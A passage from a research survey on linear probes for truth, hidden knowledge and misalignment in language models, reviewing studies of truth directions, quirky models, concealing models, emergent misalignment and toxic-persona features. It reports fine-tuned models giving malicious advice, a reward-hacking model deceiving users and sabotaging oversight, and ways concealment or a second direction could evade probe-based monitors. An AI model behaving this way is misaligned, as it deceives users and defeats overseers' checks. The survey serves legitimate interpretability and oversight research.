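Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, returned to using labelled data and prepared it more carefully. They wrote simple statements on a few topics, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and negated versions of some of them. They studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

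To decide which activations to probe, they gave the model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked it for a verdict. They ran it again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied activations from the second run into the first, one position at a time. Copying activations at the end of the statement, in the middle layers, pushed the model's verdict towards "TRUE", so the probes read activations from there.

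A probe that has learned something specific to its topic should fail on a different topic. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested them on translations of Spanish words. In the two larger models, the probes were right more than 95% of the time, whether they were trained with difference of means, logistic regression or CCS. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to the direction for "smaller than" statements, so a probe trained on only one kind could mistake true for false on the other. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions were the same.

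True sentences are often likelier than false ones, so a probe trained to detect truth might instead detect likely text. Negated statements separate truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although that makes the sentence false. For negated statements about translations, the correlation between truth and probability is −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on unrelated text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tend to be false, so the truth probes must have used something other than likelihood.

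They also steered the model along each direction to see whether it would call false statements true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. For directions trained on statements about cities and their negations, the scores in the 13-billion-parameter model were 0.85 for difference of means, 0.33 for logistic regression and 0.31 for CCS, although all three probes classified the statements about equally well.

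But the difference-of-means direction for likely text scored 0.70 on the same test. The steering experiments show that the truth direction affects the model's verdicts. They used Spanish translations without negation, for which truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so they give much weaker evidence than the probing experiments do that the direction represents truth rather than probability.

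Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* why a text predictor would develop such a direction. True statements tend to appear together, as do false ones, so a model that can distinguish the two kinds of text will better predict what follows. They trained a one-layer model on artificial text with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line. If large models learn the same way, the direction may at first represent how reliable a text is.

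### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

The statements in these experiments were not the model's own, so a probe's success on them does not show what happens when the model itself gives false answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that give false answers on cue. Each model answers correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and makes a systematic error when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 35 + 21 = 66 true and 35 + 21 = 56 false. They built 96 quirky models, one for each pairing of eight base models with 12 datasets.

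The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are identical, and then used them on Bob's, where the two differ. A probe could learn to read either answer from Alice's prompts, which recreates the problem of the two reporters in the ELK report.

In the middle layers, the probes' outputs usually still matched the correct answer, but in later layers some switched to matching the answer the model was about to give. Choosing the layer with the highest accuracy on Alice's prompts would not reliably avoid this problem, so Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer whose AUROC was at least 95% as far above chance as the best layer's. This rule needs no examples of wrong answers, so an overseer could apply it to a model whose errors nobody has found yet.

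To score a probe, they compared its AUROC, $A$, with a floor and a ceiling:

$$\text{share of the gap recovered} = \frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The ceiling comes from a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts, and the floor comes from one trained with Bob's labels on Bob's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between the two.

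In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and used them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. An overseer would face the same situation if people could check only simple answers. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. CCS recovered 54% of it. CCS is attractive mainly because it can also train on questions nobody can answer, but its share fell to 15% when it trained on all the prompts, including Bob's.

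These results are encouraging, but the right answer is probably easy to recover with this kind of error. The base models already had most of the knowledge, and the training changed only a small set of added weights. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead, the best method's share on the hard questions fell from 76% to 69% across the models they compared. A model that developed its errors gradually over a long training run might keep less of the right answer in a form a linear probe can detect.

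Mallen and colleagues also tried flagging unusual examples without working out the right answer. They recorded the pattern of probe scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new example departed from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. A large departure shows only that something is unusual, and the cause could be harmless.

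### One direction or several

Probes that transfer from numbers to Spanish, or from Alice to Bob, suggest that a model has a single direction for truth. Negation has been the main evidence against this. Levinstein and Herrmann, two early critics of truth probes, found that probes often failed on statements containing "not", and saw this as a flaw in the method. Bao, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that whether probes handle negation depends on the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B.

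Success here required only an AUROC better than chance (0.5), but the trend matches Marks and Tegmark's finding that truth directions line up better in larger models. Bao and colleagues also trained the same probes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Those probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the probes alone did not produce the direction.

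Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that the answer also depends on the layer and the task. They probed every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using facts and arithmetic. The table gives some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
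| Single facts ("Paris is in France") | The same kind | From 4 | Close to 1 |
| Single facts | Negated facts | 4 to 10 | About 0 |
| One-step arithmetic | Facts, negated facts and pairs of facts | 25 | 0.96 |
| Whether two cities are both in a country | Counting a country's cities in a list of five | 25 | 0.57 |
| Counting in a list of five | The same kind | 25 | 0.82 |
| Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | 25 | Below 0.65 |

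An AUROC of about 0 means that the probe separated true statements from false ones but in reverse, ranking nearly every false statement above every true one. In these early layers, the direction that separates true from false points one way for ordinary statements and the opposite way for negated ones. By the middle layers, most of the variation related to truth lies along a direction that negation does not reverse. Bürger and colleagues had earlier concluded that models represent truth in a two-dimensional plane, with one direction that negation reverses and one that it doesn't. They studied layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong, so the plane may be a transitional stage in the model's processing.

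The counting results are harder to explain away than the arithmetic results. A probe trained on the five-city lists scores 0.82, so the activations contain much information about whether the count is right, but the probe trained on two cities detects almost none of it. For three-step arithmetic, the model may not have computed the answer by the full stop. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the questions themselves, and their harder statements are also longer.

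The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each factual statement, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the statement alone. Adding the question also made the probes trained on arithmetic transfer better to facts. One explanation is that a model does not always fully check whether a statement is true, but checks more thoroughly when asked. Burns and colleagues had already listed as a limitation that a probe can find the model's assessment of a statement only if the model makes one.

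*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings by proposing that broad and narrow truth directions exist side by side. Other researchers have pictured this family of directions as a cone. The paper compares five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and several kinds of lying. Probes trained on one kind often did poorly on another, but a single probe trained on all of them did well. The angle between two probes, adjusted for how the activations vary, almost perfectly predicted how well one would work on the other's data. Narrow directions were better for steering, but the probe results favor training a detector on many kinds of statement.

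### Effects of context

People often change their minds about a statement when they learn something relevant, so a probe for belief should respond to context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* by comparing the probe's output for a hypothesis, such as "The children are wet", with and without a preceding premise, such as "Four children are playing in some water".

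One logistic-regression probe on Llama-2-7B gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 without a premise. The average rose to 0.78 after a premise that supported the hypothesis and fell to 0.24 after one that contradicted it. The probe was trained on statements without premises, so its sensitivity to them came from the model. Schouten and colleagues then replaced the premises with random characters, which moved the probe's output about as far on average as the real premises had. An unrelated sentence moved it 90% as far. Training the probe on examples with premises roughly halved the error from random characters and reduced the error from unrelated sentences by about a third.

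Bao and colleagues found much less sensitivity in a different setting. Before each multiple-choice question, they gave Llama-3.1-8B five worked examples, either all correct or with three wrong, and the probes performed almost identically in both cases. The two findings are compatible because Bao and colleagues mainly measured how well the probes ranked answers, and a shift that affects true and false answers equally leaves the ranking unchanged. If a monitor uses a fixed threshold, however, irrelevant text could shift an honest statement's score across it.

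Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the direction when making inferences. They moved the activations of a supporting premise towards "false" without changing the text. The probe's output for the hypothesis fell by up to about ten percentage points. This suggests that the model uses the premise's position along the direction when it assesses what follows, although the effect is small and the model may use other mechanisms too.

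### What is true, what the model believes and what people say

A probe trained on simple facts could be tracking what is true, what the model believes or what people commonly say. All three agree on "Paris is in France". Researchers need statements on which they differ to tell them apart, and most of the datasets contain very few. Marks and Tegmark admit that their datasets cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", and Bao and colleagues think their probes probably capture an overlap between accepted belief and fact.

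Negated statements rule out the simplest version of the third possibility, in which the probe measures how likely the wording is. They do not rule out that the probe measures popular belief, since hardly anyone believes that Paris is outside France. To test that, researchers need false statements that many people believe. The TruthfulQA dataset contains questions that tend to lead models to repeat misconceptions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that probes ranked answers to these questions better than the models' own confidence did, even on the half of the questions where the models were most confident.

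*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares false statements that people of an earlier era accepted with statements that were false by that era's standards too. A probe that separates the two groups is nearly perpendicular to the truth probe. The model therefore represents "people then believed this" separately from "this is true", at least for eras whose errors are now well known. According to the paper, however, its truth probes might track how coherent or likely a statement is.

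Separating what a model believes from what is true is harder. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* defines a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers ask each question five times, then tell the model to play a character who denies the facts, and check whether a probe still recovers the default belief. This distinguishes the model's belief from the character's, but not from the truth, because the researchers discard every question the assistant gets wrong. The quirky models have a similar limitation, because the model had already learned the right answers before Bob's errors were deliberately added.

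Questions on which a model is sincerely mistaken would show whether a probe tracks truth or the model's beliefs. If the probe makes the same mistakes as the model, it is tracking belief, which is what a lie detector needs. A probe cannot supply a fact that the model has never represented, so the more serious risk is that it tracks someone else's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect this risk to remain with better methods, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

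Researchers can also change what a model believes while keeping the statements the same. *Social Priors* (2026) describes versions of the model Qwen3-32B, each trained to treat one of four accounts of the world as true and the other three as false. One model therefore accepts a claim that others reject, whether or not the claim is actually true. If the probe detects belief, negating the claim should lower its score in the model that accepts it and raise it in the models that reject it. This test requires a probe that still works after the extra training. A truth direction fitted once, on the original model, ranked ordinary true statements above false ones in all 15 models tested, with AUROCs from 0.94 to 1.00. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of false statements, however, it typically identified only half of the true ones.

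## Whether hidden states hold more than the output reveals

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting information that the model already conveys in its output, rather than latent knowledge. The model can convey this information by giving the right answer or by assigning wrong answers a low probability. To find out whether a model holds knowledge that it doesn't express, researchers have to compare the information in its activations (often called hidden states) with the information in its output.

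### A measure of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this comparison into a definition. They take a question and a set of candidate answers, some right and some wrong, and use a scoring method $S$ to give each candidate a number. According to that method, the model's knowledge of the answer is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

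$$K(S) = \frac{\text{pairs in which } S(\text{right}) > S(\text{wrong})}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

This is almost the same as an AUROC computed on a single question. A probe can do well across many questions by detecting which ones are hard for the model, but that doesn't help within a single question, where the probe has to score the right answer above the wrong ones.

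An external score may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score may also use activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score beats every external one:

$$\text{gap} = \bar K(S_{\text{internal}}) - \max_{S_{\text{external}}} \bar K(S_{\text{external}})$$

The bars stand for averages over all the questions, and the gap has to be large enough to be statistically significant.

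One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", put to the model Gemma 2 9B. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives four scores for each candidate answer. One of them, P(True), is the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether the candidate is correct.

| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Same, adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
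|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo" above two. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", which does not count. The best external score is therefore 5/8, or 0.625, and the gap is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. The gap would have been 0.625 if Gekhman and colleagues had looked only at the probability of writing each answer.

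### Facts that models recognise but do not produce

Gekhman and colleagues made this comparison on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was not among them. Their probe was a logistic regression on the activations for a question and a candidate answer. They kept the people and things in the probe's training questions out of the test questions, so the probe could not have memorised the facts it was tested on.

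The probe beat all three external scores on all four kinds of question for each of the three models. The average gap was 40% in relative terms, so a rise in $K$ from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as a 40% gap. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B, 48% for Mistral-7B and only 14% for Llama-3-8B. A smaller test on Qwen3-32B gave a gap of 12.5%. P(True) was the best external score every time, and without it Llama's gap would have been considerably larger.

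For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. Some of these cases could be luck, since a random score would rank the right answer above four wrong ones a fifth of the time. Still, the finding suggests that a model can recognise an answer that it would practically never write.

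The probe's practical benefit was small. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, compared with 23.7% for the sampled answers that the probe ranked highest and 22.3% for those with the highest probability.

Gekhman and colleagues describe the gap they measured between internal and external knowledge as a lower bound, because a better internal score might reveal more knowledge. But their definition subtracts the best of all possible external scores, and they tried only a few, so a better external score would shrink the gap. They also trained the probe on labelled answers to 2,000 questions but did not train the external scores.

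### Economic statistics

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, found a large gap between the answers models wrote and the estimates that could be drawn from their hidden states. They gave models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and compared the number the model wrote with an estimate from a linear model trained on the activations at the last token. They trained the linear model on counties in some states and tested it on counties in others. They scored each method by rank correlation, which measures how well it ordered the counties. For the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, the linear model's correlation was on average 16 percentage points higher than that of the written answers, across US counties and listed companies.

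Most of this advantage came from obscure statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. For these, the models tended to write the same few plausible numbers for many different counties. For common statistics such as population, the written answers were at least as good as the linear model's estimates. Letting a model reason before answering did not consistently help, although it improved the answers for the three county statistics on which the ordinary model had done worst.

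It is less clear that the language models knew the obscure statistics. The linear model was trained on true figures, so it could have learned connections that the language model never made. If the activations represent a county as poor and rural, for example, a few dozen labelled counties might be enough to teach the linear model that such places have more overdue mortgages. The results for companies fit this explanation, because on most variables the linear model did equally well when the prompt contained only the company's name.

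Buckmann and colleagues also ran a test that avoids much of this problem. They trained a small neural network on true figures for other statistics, but only on the language model's written answers for the statistic being estimated. The network's estimates still beat those answers by 7.2 points on average. This is better evidence of hidden knowledge because the training included no true figures for that statistic, although some of the gain may come from smoothing out random errors in the written answers.

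### How the format of the question affects the gap

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported an even larger gap in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They used 50 questions to compute the direction from the mean hidden state for wrong answers to the mean for right ones, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. They then answered new multiple-choice questions by picking the option furthest along this direction. This raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, from 48% to 80%. They concluded that models represent which answer is correct but often fail to express it in their output.

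The 48% came from cloze scoring. The researcher gives the model the question without the options, then calculates how likely it is to continue with each one, adjusting for length. This penalises correct answers with unusual wording. For example, if the question is what plants take from the air to make sugar, a model might give a high probability to "carbon dioxide" and a low one to "a gas that animals breathe out", even if it has learned that the description is correct.

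A more natural way to question the model is to list the options as A, B, C and D and compare the probabilities of the four letters. The wording of an option then matters much less, and the model can compare the options. Armstrong and colleagues used only cloze scoring as an output baseline, so their gain does not show that the hidden states held knowledge the model could not express. The model might have given many of the same right answers if they had listed the options.

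The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, the dataset of common misconceptions, where the direction beat cloze scoring by 38 to 52 points. But these gains required a direction built from TruthfulQA's own examples. In the three smallest models, a direction built from ARC-Challenge gained only 5 to 13 points. Right answers in TruthfulQA often correct a popular myth, so they may have a cautious tone, and a direction built from 50 examples could capture that tone without representing the facts. Testing a classifier that uses only the answers' text would help settle this.

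Using the direction to choose among a model's free-form answers to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, lowered accuracy slightly, from 36.0% to 35.3%. Choosing the best answer every time would have given 46.7%. The researchers attributed the poor result to the difference in format between these answers and the short ones used to find the direction.

The objection about cloze scoring applies less to Gekhman and colleagues' study, because they computed P(True) by asking the model directly whether each answer was correct. But they asked about one candidate at a time. Gemma might have broken the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" if both had appeared in the same prompt.

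### Training the output baseline as well

Asking well removes one unfair advantage of probes, but they have another, which is that they learn from labelled examples. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, gave the output the same advantage. They trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from the answer itself, its length and format, its full text, the prompt, and a set of confidence signals that included token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. They then added activations and measured the improvement:

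$$\Delta_H = \mathrm{AUROC}(\text{output} + \text{activations}) - \mathrm{AUROC}(\text{output})$$

Two models were tested on cybersecurity with a recall task and a multiple-choice task. In the recall task, the models had to give the catalogue identifier of a software weakness or an attack technique, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a nonexistent identifier.

| Model and task | Output | Activations | Both | Gain from activations |
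|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

Activations alone reach AUROCs above 0.9 on the recall task, but they add almost nothing to what the output already reveals. Subtracting the output's score from the activations' score, as Gekhman and colleagues do, would give a negative gap. $\Delta_H$ can still be slightly positive, because the activations can correct a few of the output's mistakes even though they are less accurate overall.

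The recall result is probably weak evidence about what the models know, however. A classifier that saw only Qwen's identifiers scored 0.9826. The same identifier could appear in both the training and the test data, so the classifier could have learned which ones were fake, even though the language model might not know. A trained output baseline can therefore understate hidden knowledge, just as an untrained one can overstate it.

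The multiple-choice results are more informative. In them, the gain from adding activations depends on how much of the output the baseline includes. Llama usually explained its choice, and when Li, Ma and Wang added the full text of its responses to the baseline, the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Qwen usually gave only a letter, so the same change made little difference. Removing the confidence signals made activations look more valuable, but it also made the combined detector worse. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) reports a similar overlap across 14 models, where controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the signal that probes had found.

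A probe can also get its information from the question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained probes on a model's activations just before it began to answer, to predict whether the answer would be correct. A question that mentions 2025 may concern events after the model's training data ends, so a classifier without access to the model could guess that the answer will be wrong. Kazei therefore compared the probes with classifiers trained on the question's text and features such as its subject and expected difficulty. On a new set of 784 questions, activations from Qwen3-1.7B added 2.4 points of accuracy. They added 3.0 points on questions about events before the cutoff, but reduced accuracy by 2.5 points on the obscure questions among these. All three differences were within the variation between test splits.

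Llama 3.2 3B's activations added 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Size does not seem to explain the gap, since Qwen3-4B, which is larger than both, gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suggests that a stage of Llama 3's training that taught it to refuse questions it tended to get wrong may have strengthened the signal. The experiment cannot separate this from other differences between the two model families.

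Llama showed a large gain in Kazei's study but a small gap in Gekhman and colleagues' study, possibly because the studies made different comparisons. Kazei compared activations with the question, while Gekhman and colleagues compared them with the output. If a model's activations clearly represent its errors, and its confidence and refusals also reflect them, the model would do well on the first comparison and show little hidden knowledge on the second. This explanation is only plausible, because the two studies used different Llama models.

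For ordinary factual questions, careful prompting and use of the model's output probabilities can recover much of what a probe finds. The remaining gap is often small, but it varies with the model and the task. Gekhman and colleagues report answers that a model recognises but never writes, and these cases are hard to dismiss.

### Mistaken models and concealing models

These studies mostly concern models that had no reason to hide anything, and a gap in such a model is not evidence of deception. A talk on the paper *Cognitive Dissonance* gives the example of a model whose answers are right 70% of the time, while a probe on its activations is right 75% of the time. These figures do not show on which questions the probe and the model differ, so they do not establish that the model knows the truth in the other 5% of cases and says something false anyway. Out of 100 questions, the probe might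 get right all 70 that the model did and 5 more, or it might get right only 55 of those 70 and 20 of the other 30. In the second case, the probe and the model are both imperfect and make different mistakes.

A small gap in a mistaken model also does not show that the gap would be small in a concealing model. The output baselines work because an ordinary model's confidence usually reflects what it represents, and training a model to conceal something could break this connection. Suppose a model represents the B58 as a Volvo but has learned in training to hide this, so that both Volvo answers get a lower P(True) than any other candidate. P(True) would then rank none of the eight pairs correctly. If the probe still ranked all eight correctly, the gap would be 1.

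Strictly applied, Gekhman and colleagues' definition gives a different result, because it subtracts the best possible external score. Reversing the order of P(True) gives one such external score, and it would rank all eight pairs correctly. By this definition, a model that lied in this way about everything would therefore have no hidden knowledge. But an overseer would have to know that the model was lying before reversing the score, and the reversal would fail if the model lied only about some subjects. When the concern is concealment, a fairer baseline is the best output score that an overseer could choose without knowing which answers are lies.

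A concealing model may also hold more to detect than a mistaken one. Kazei points out that an answer's correctness depends on the world as well as the model, so a mistaken model need not represent its mistake. But the model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so something in that computation must encode the refusal. The probe results fit this argument in two of the three models. For telling refusals from wrong answers, activations added 7.4 points to the question baseline in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B. By the same reasoning, a model that withholds an answer selectively must represent something that determines when to withhold it, though a probe might still be unable to read the answer itself.

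Intervening on refusal can help show whether a model lacks an answer or is withholding it. When Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B away from refusing, it gave wrong answers to 77% of the questions it had previously refused, which suggests that it did not know most of the answers. When Goel and colleagues weakened refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, most of its wrong answers became right, because the model knew the answers. Both experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Measuring how much a model conceals also requires knowing the hidden information in advance, which is why researchers train models to keep known secrets.

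## Directions for deception and misalignment

A direction related to misalignment can represent a trait or a state. A trait is a tendency to act badly in many situations, and researchers usually look for one by comparing a model that misbehaves with a version that does not. A state holds at a particular moment, such as when the model says something it believes is false. Researchers look for one by comparing honest and dishonest answers from the same model. In the used-car example, a trait direction might show that the chatbot tends to mislead buyers, and a state direction might show that its current answer is deceptive, but neither would reveal that the car had crashed.

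### Emergent misalignment

Most research on trait directions uses fine-tuned models, which are finished models trained further on a small dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training on bad examples produces broad misbehaviour.

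Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the bad examples need not involve code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misbehaviour, although a reward contains much less information than a written example.

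Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. In their account, fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens a malicious character because that makes the examples more probable, but it also brings out the character's other habits. The change is easy to undo. A model that had learned from insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers after further training on just 120 examples of secure code.

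### A direction shared by several fine-tuned models

If fine-tuning strengthens something the model already represents, different bad datasets might change the activations in similar ways. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, and 18.8% of its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. At each of the model's 48 layers, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation over its aligned answers from the average over its misaligned ones. Adding one of the middle-layer directions to the ordinary chat model's activations caused up to half of its answers to be misaligned.

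The ablation tests used a direction from a lighter fine-tune, which trained only nine small added components on the same medical data. Removing this direction throughout the model reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1%. Removing it from a model fine-tuned on dangerous advice about extreme sports, with 336 added components, reduced the rate from 20.2% to 4.5%. The two models therefore shared something that produced much of their misbehaviour.

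The researchers also caused emergent misalignment by training a single added component that in effect adds one fixed vector to the activations, at a strength that varies from token to token. This vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the difference-of-means direction at the same layer, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. The low similarity is puzzling because both vectors cause misalignment.

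Two nearly perpendicular vectors can have the same effect if later layers ignore most of what they contain. Take $a = (1,5,0)$ and $b = (1,0,5)$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{26}\,\sqrt{26}} \approx 0.04.$$

If the rest of the network uses only the first entry, adding either vector changes the output in exactly the same way.

There is some evidence that this happens in Qwen. Removing the difference-of-means direction from the added vector reduced misalignment by 30%, so the part they share contributes to misalignment, but most of the added vector's effect must come from the rest of it. The two also become more alike as the model processes them, and the changes they cause in later activations have a cosine similarity of 0.42. Two directions can therefore have the same effect without a small angle between them, so a monitor that reads one direction at one layer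 could miss misalignment that enters along another.

### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for what fine-tuning had changed in GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The team ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

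The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Among the models they compared, the increase in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the rest. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm and satire.

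The researchers then mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad, though the models still scored 0% for misalignment.

This is good evidence that developers can use the feature as a warning about their training data, since more data of the same kind did cause misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence that the models trained on 5% bad data were misaligned. Forty-four questions could easily miss a rare behaviour, but the feature may also have risen too little to affect any answer. The warning was better supported for a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main test and had a more active toxic persona feature, but in other tests it deceived users and sabotaged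 oversight more often.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the feature was easier than a real audit would be. They already knew how the models misbehaved, and they used questions that elicited the behaviour both to rank the features and to test them. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but an auditor would have to recognise them among the others. The toxic persona feature also accounts for only part of the misbehaviour. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which other features could produce.

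### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

A simpler approach compares average activations and needs no dictionary of features. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, then ran each model and its original on the same 115 prompts, most of them unrelated to programming. The difference between their average activations at the final layer gave a direction that separated the fine-tuned model's activations from the original's with 99.6% accuracy in all four cases.

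Any fine-tuning that shifts the activations consistently could produce such a high score by making two versions of a model easy to tell apart. As a control, Syed fine-tuned one of the models, Qwen, on secure code with the same settings. This time the accuracy was 50% and the measured difference was zero. This is the right control, but a difference of exactly zero is odd, since changing a model's weights should change its activations at least slightly. The control would be worth repeating on the other three models.

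Syed also subtracted the direction while the fine-tuned models were running. The table shows how many of the 115 prompts each model answered with unwanted code or references to insecure programming.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 | 70 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 83 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 49 | 28 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 4 | 55 | 17 |

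In every model but Gemma, random vectors of the same length had less than half this effect, and in Gemma the result depended on which random vector Syed used. Adding the direction to the original models, however, raised the count only from 4 to 14 in Qwen and did not change it in the others.

The experiment's main weakness is its measure of misalignment. When a model answers an unrelated question with code, the effects of its training on code have spread too far, but the answer may be neither harmful nor deceptive. The experiment shows that fine-tuning left a removable trace in the activations, but not that the trace represents bad intentions.

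Syed then tried to transfer directions between models, using a linear map fitted to their activations on the same prompts. A direction from Qwen reduced Llama's count from 79 to 33, but a random vector produced at least half of that reduction. All six transfers that reduced unwanted code failed at least one such control. Without the controls, these transfers would have looked like evidence that different model families share a misalignment direction.

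### Whether a model accepts harmful claims

A model might also be misaligned in what it accepts as true. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) adapts Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) to study this. Its method, Polarity-Aware CCS, uses pairs of opposing statements, one safe and one harmful, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". The safe statement becomes $s^+$ when "Yes" is added and $s^-$ when "No" is added, and the harmful one becomes $h^+$ and $h^-$ in the same way. A CCS probe then assigns a probability to each of the four texts.

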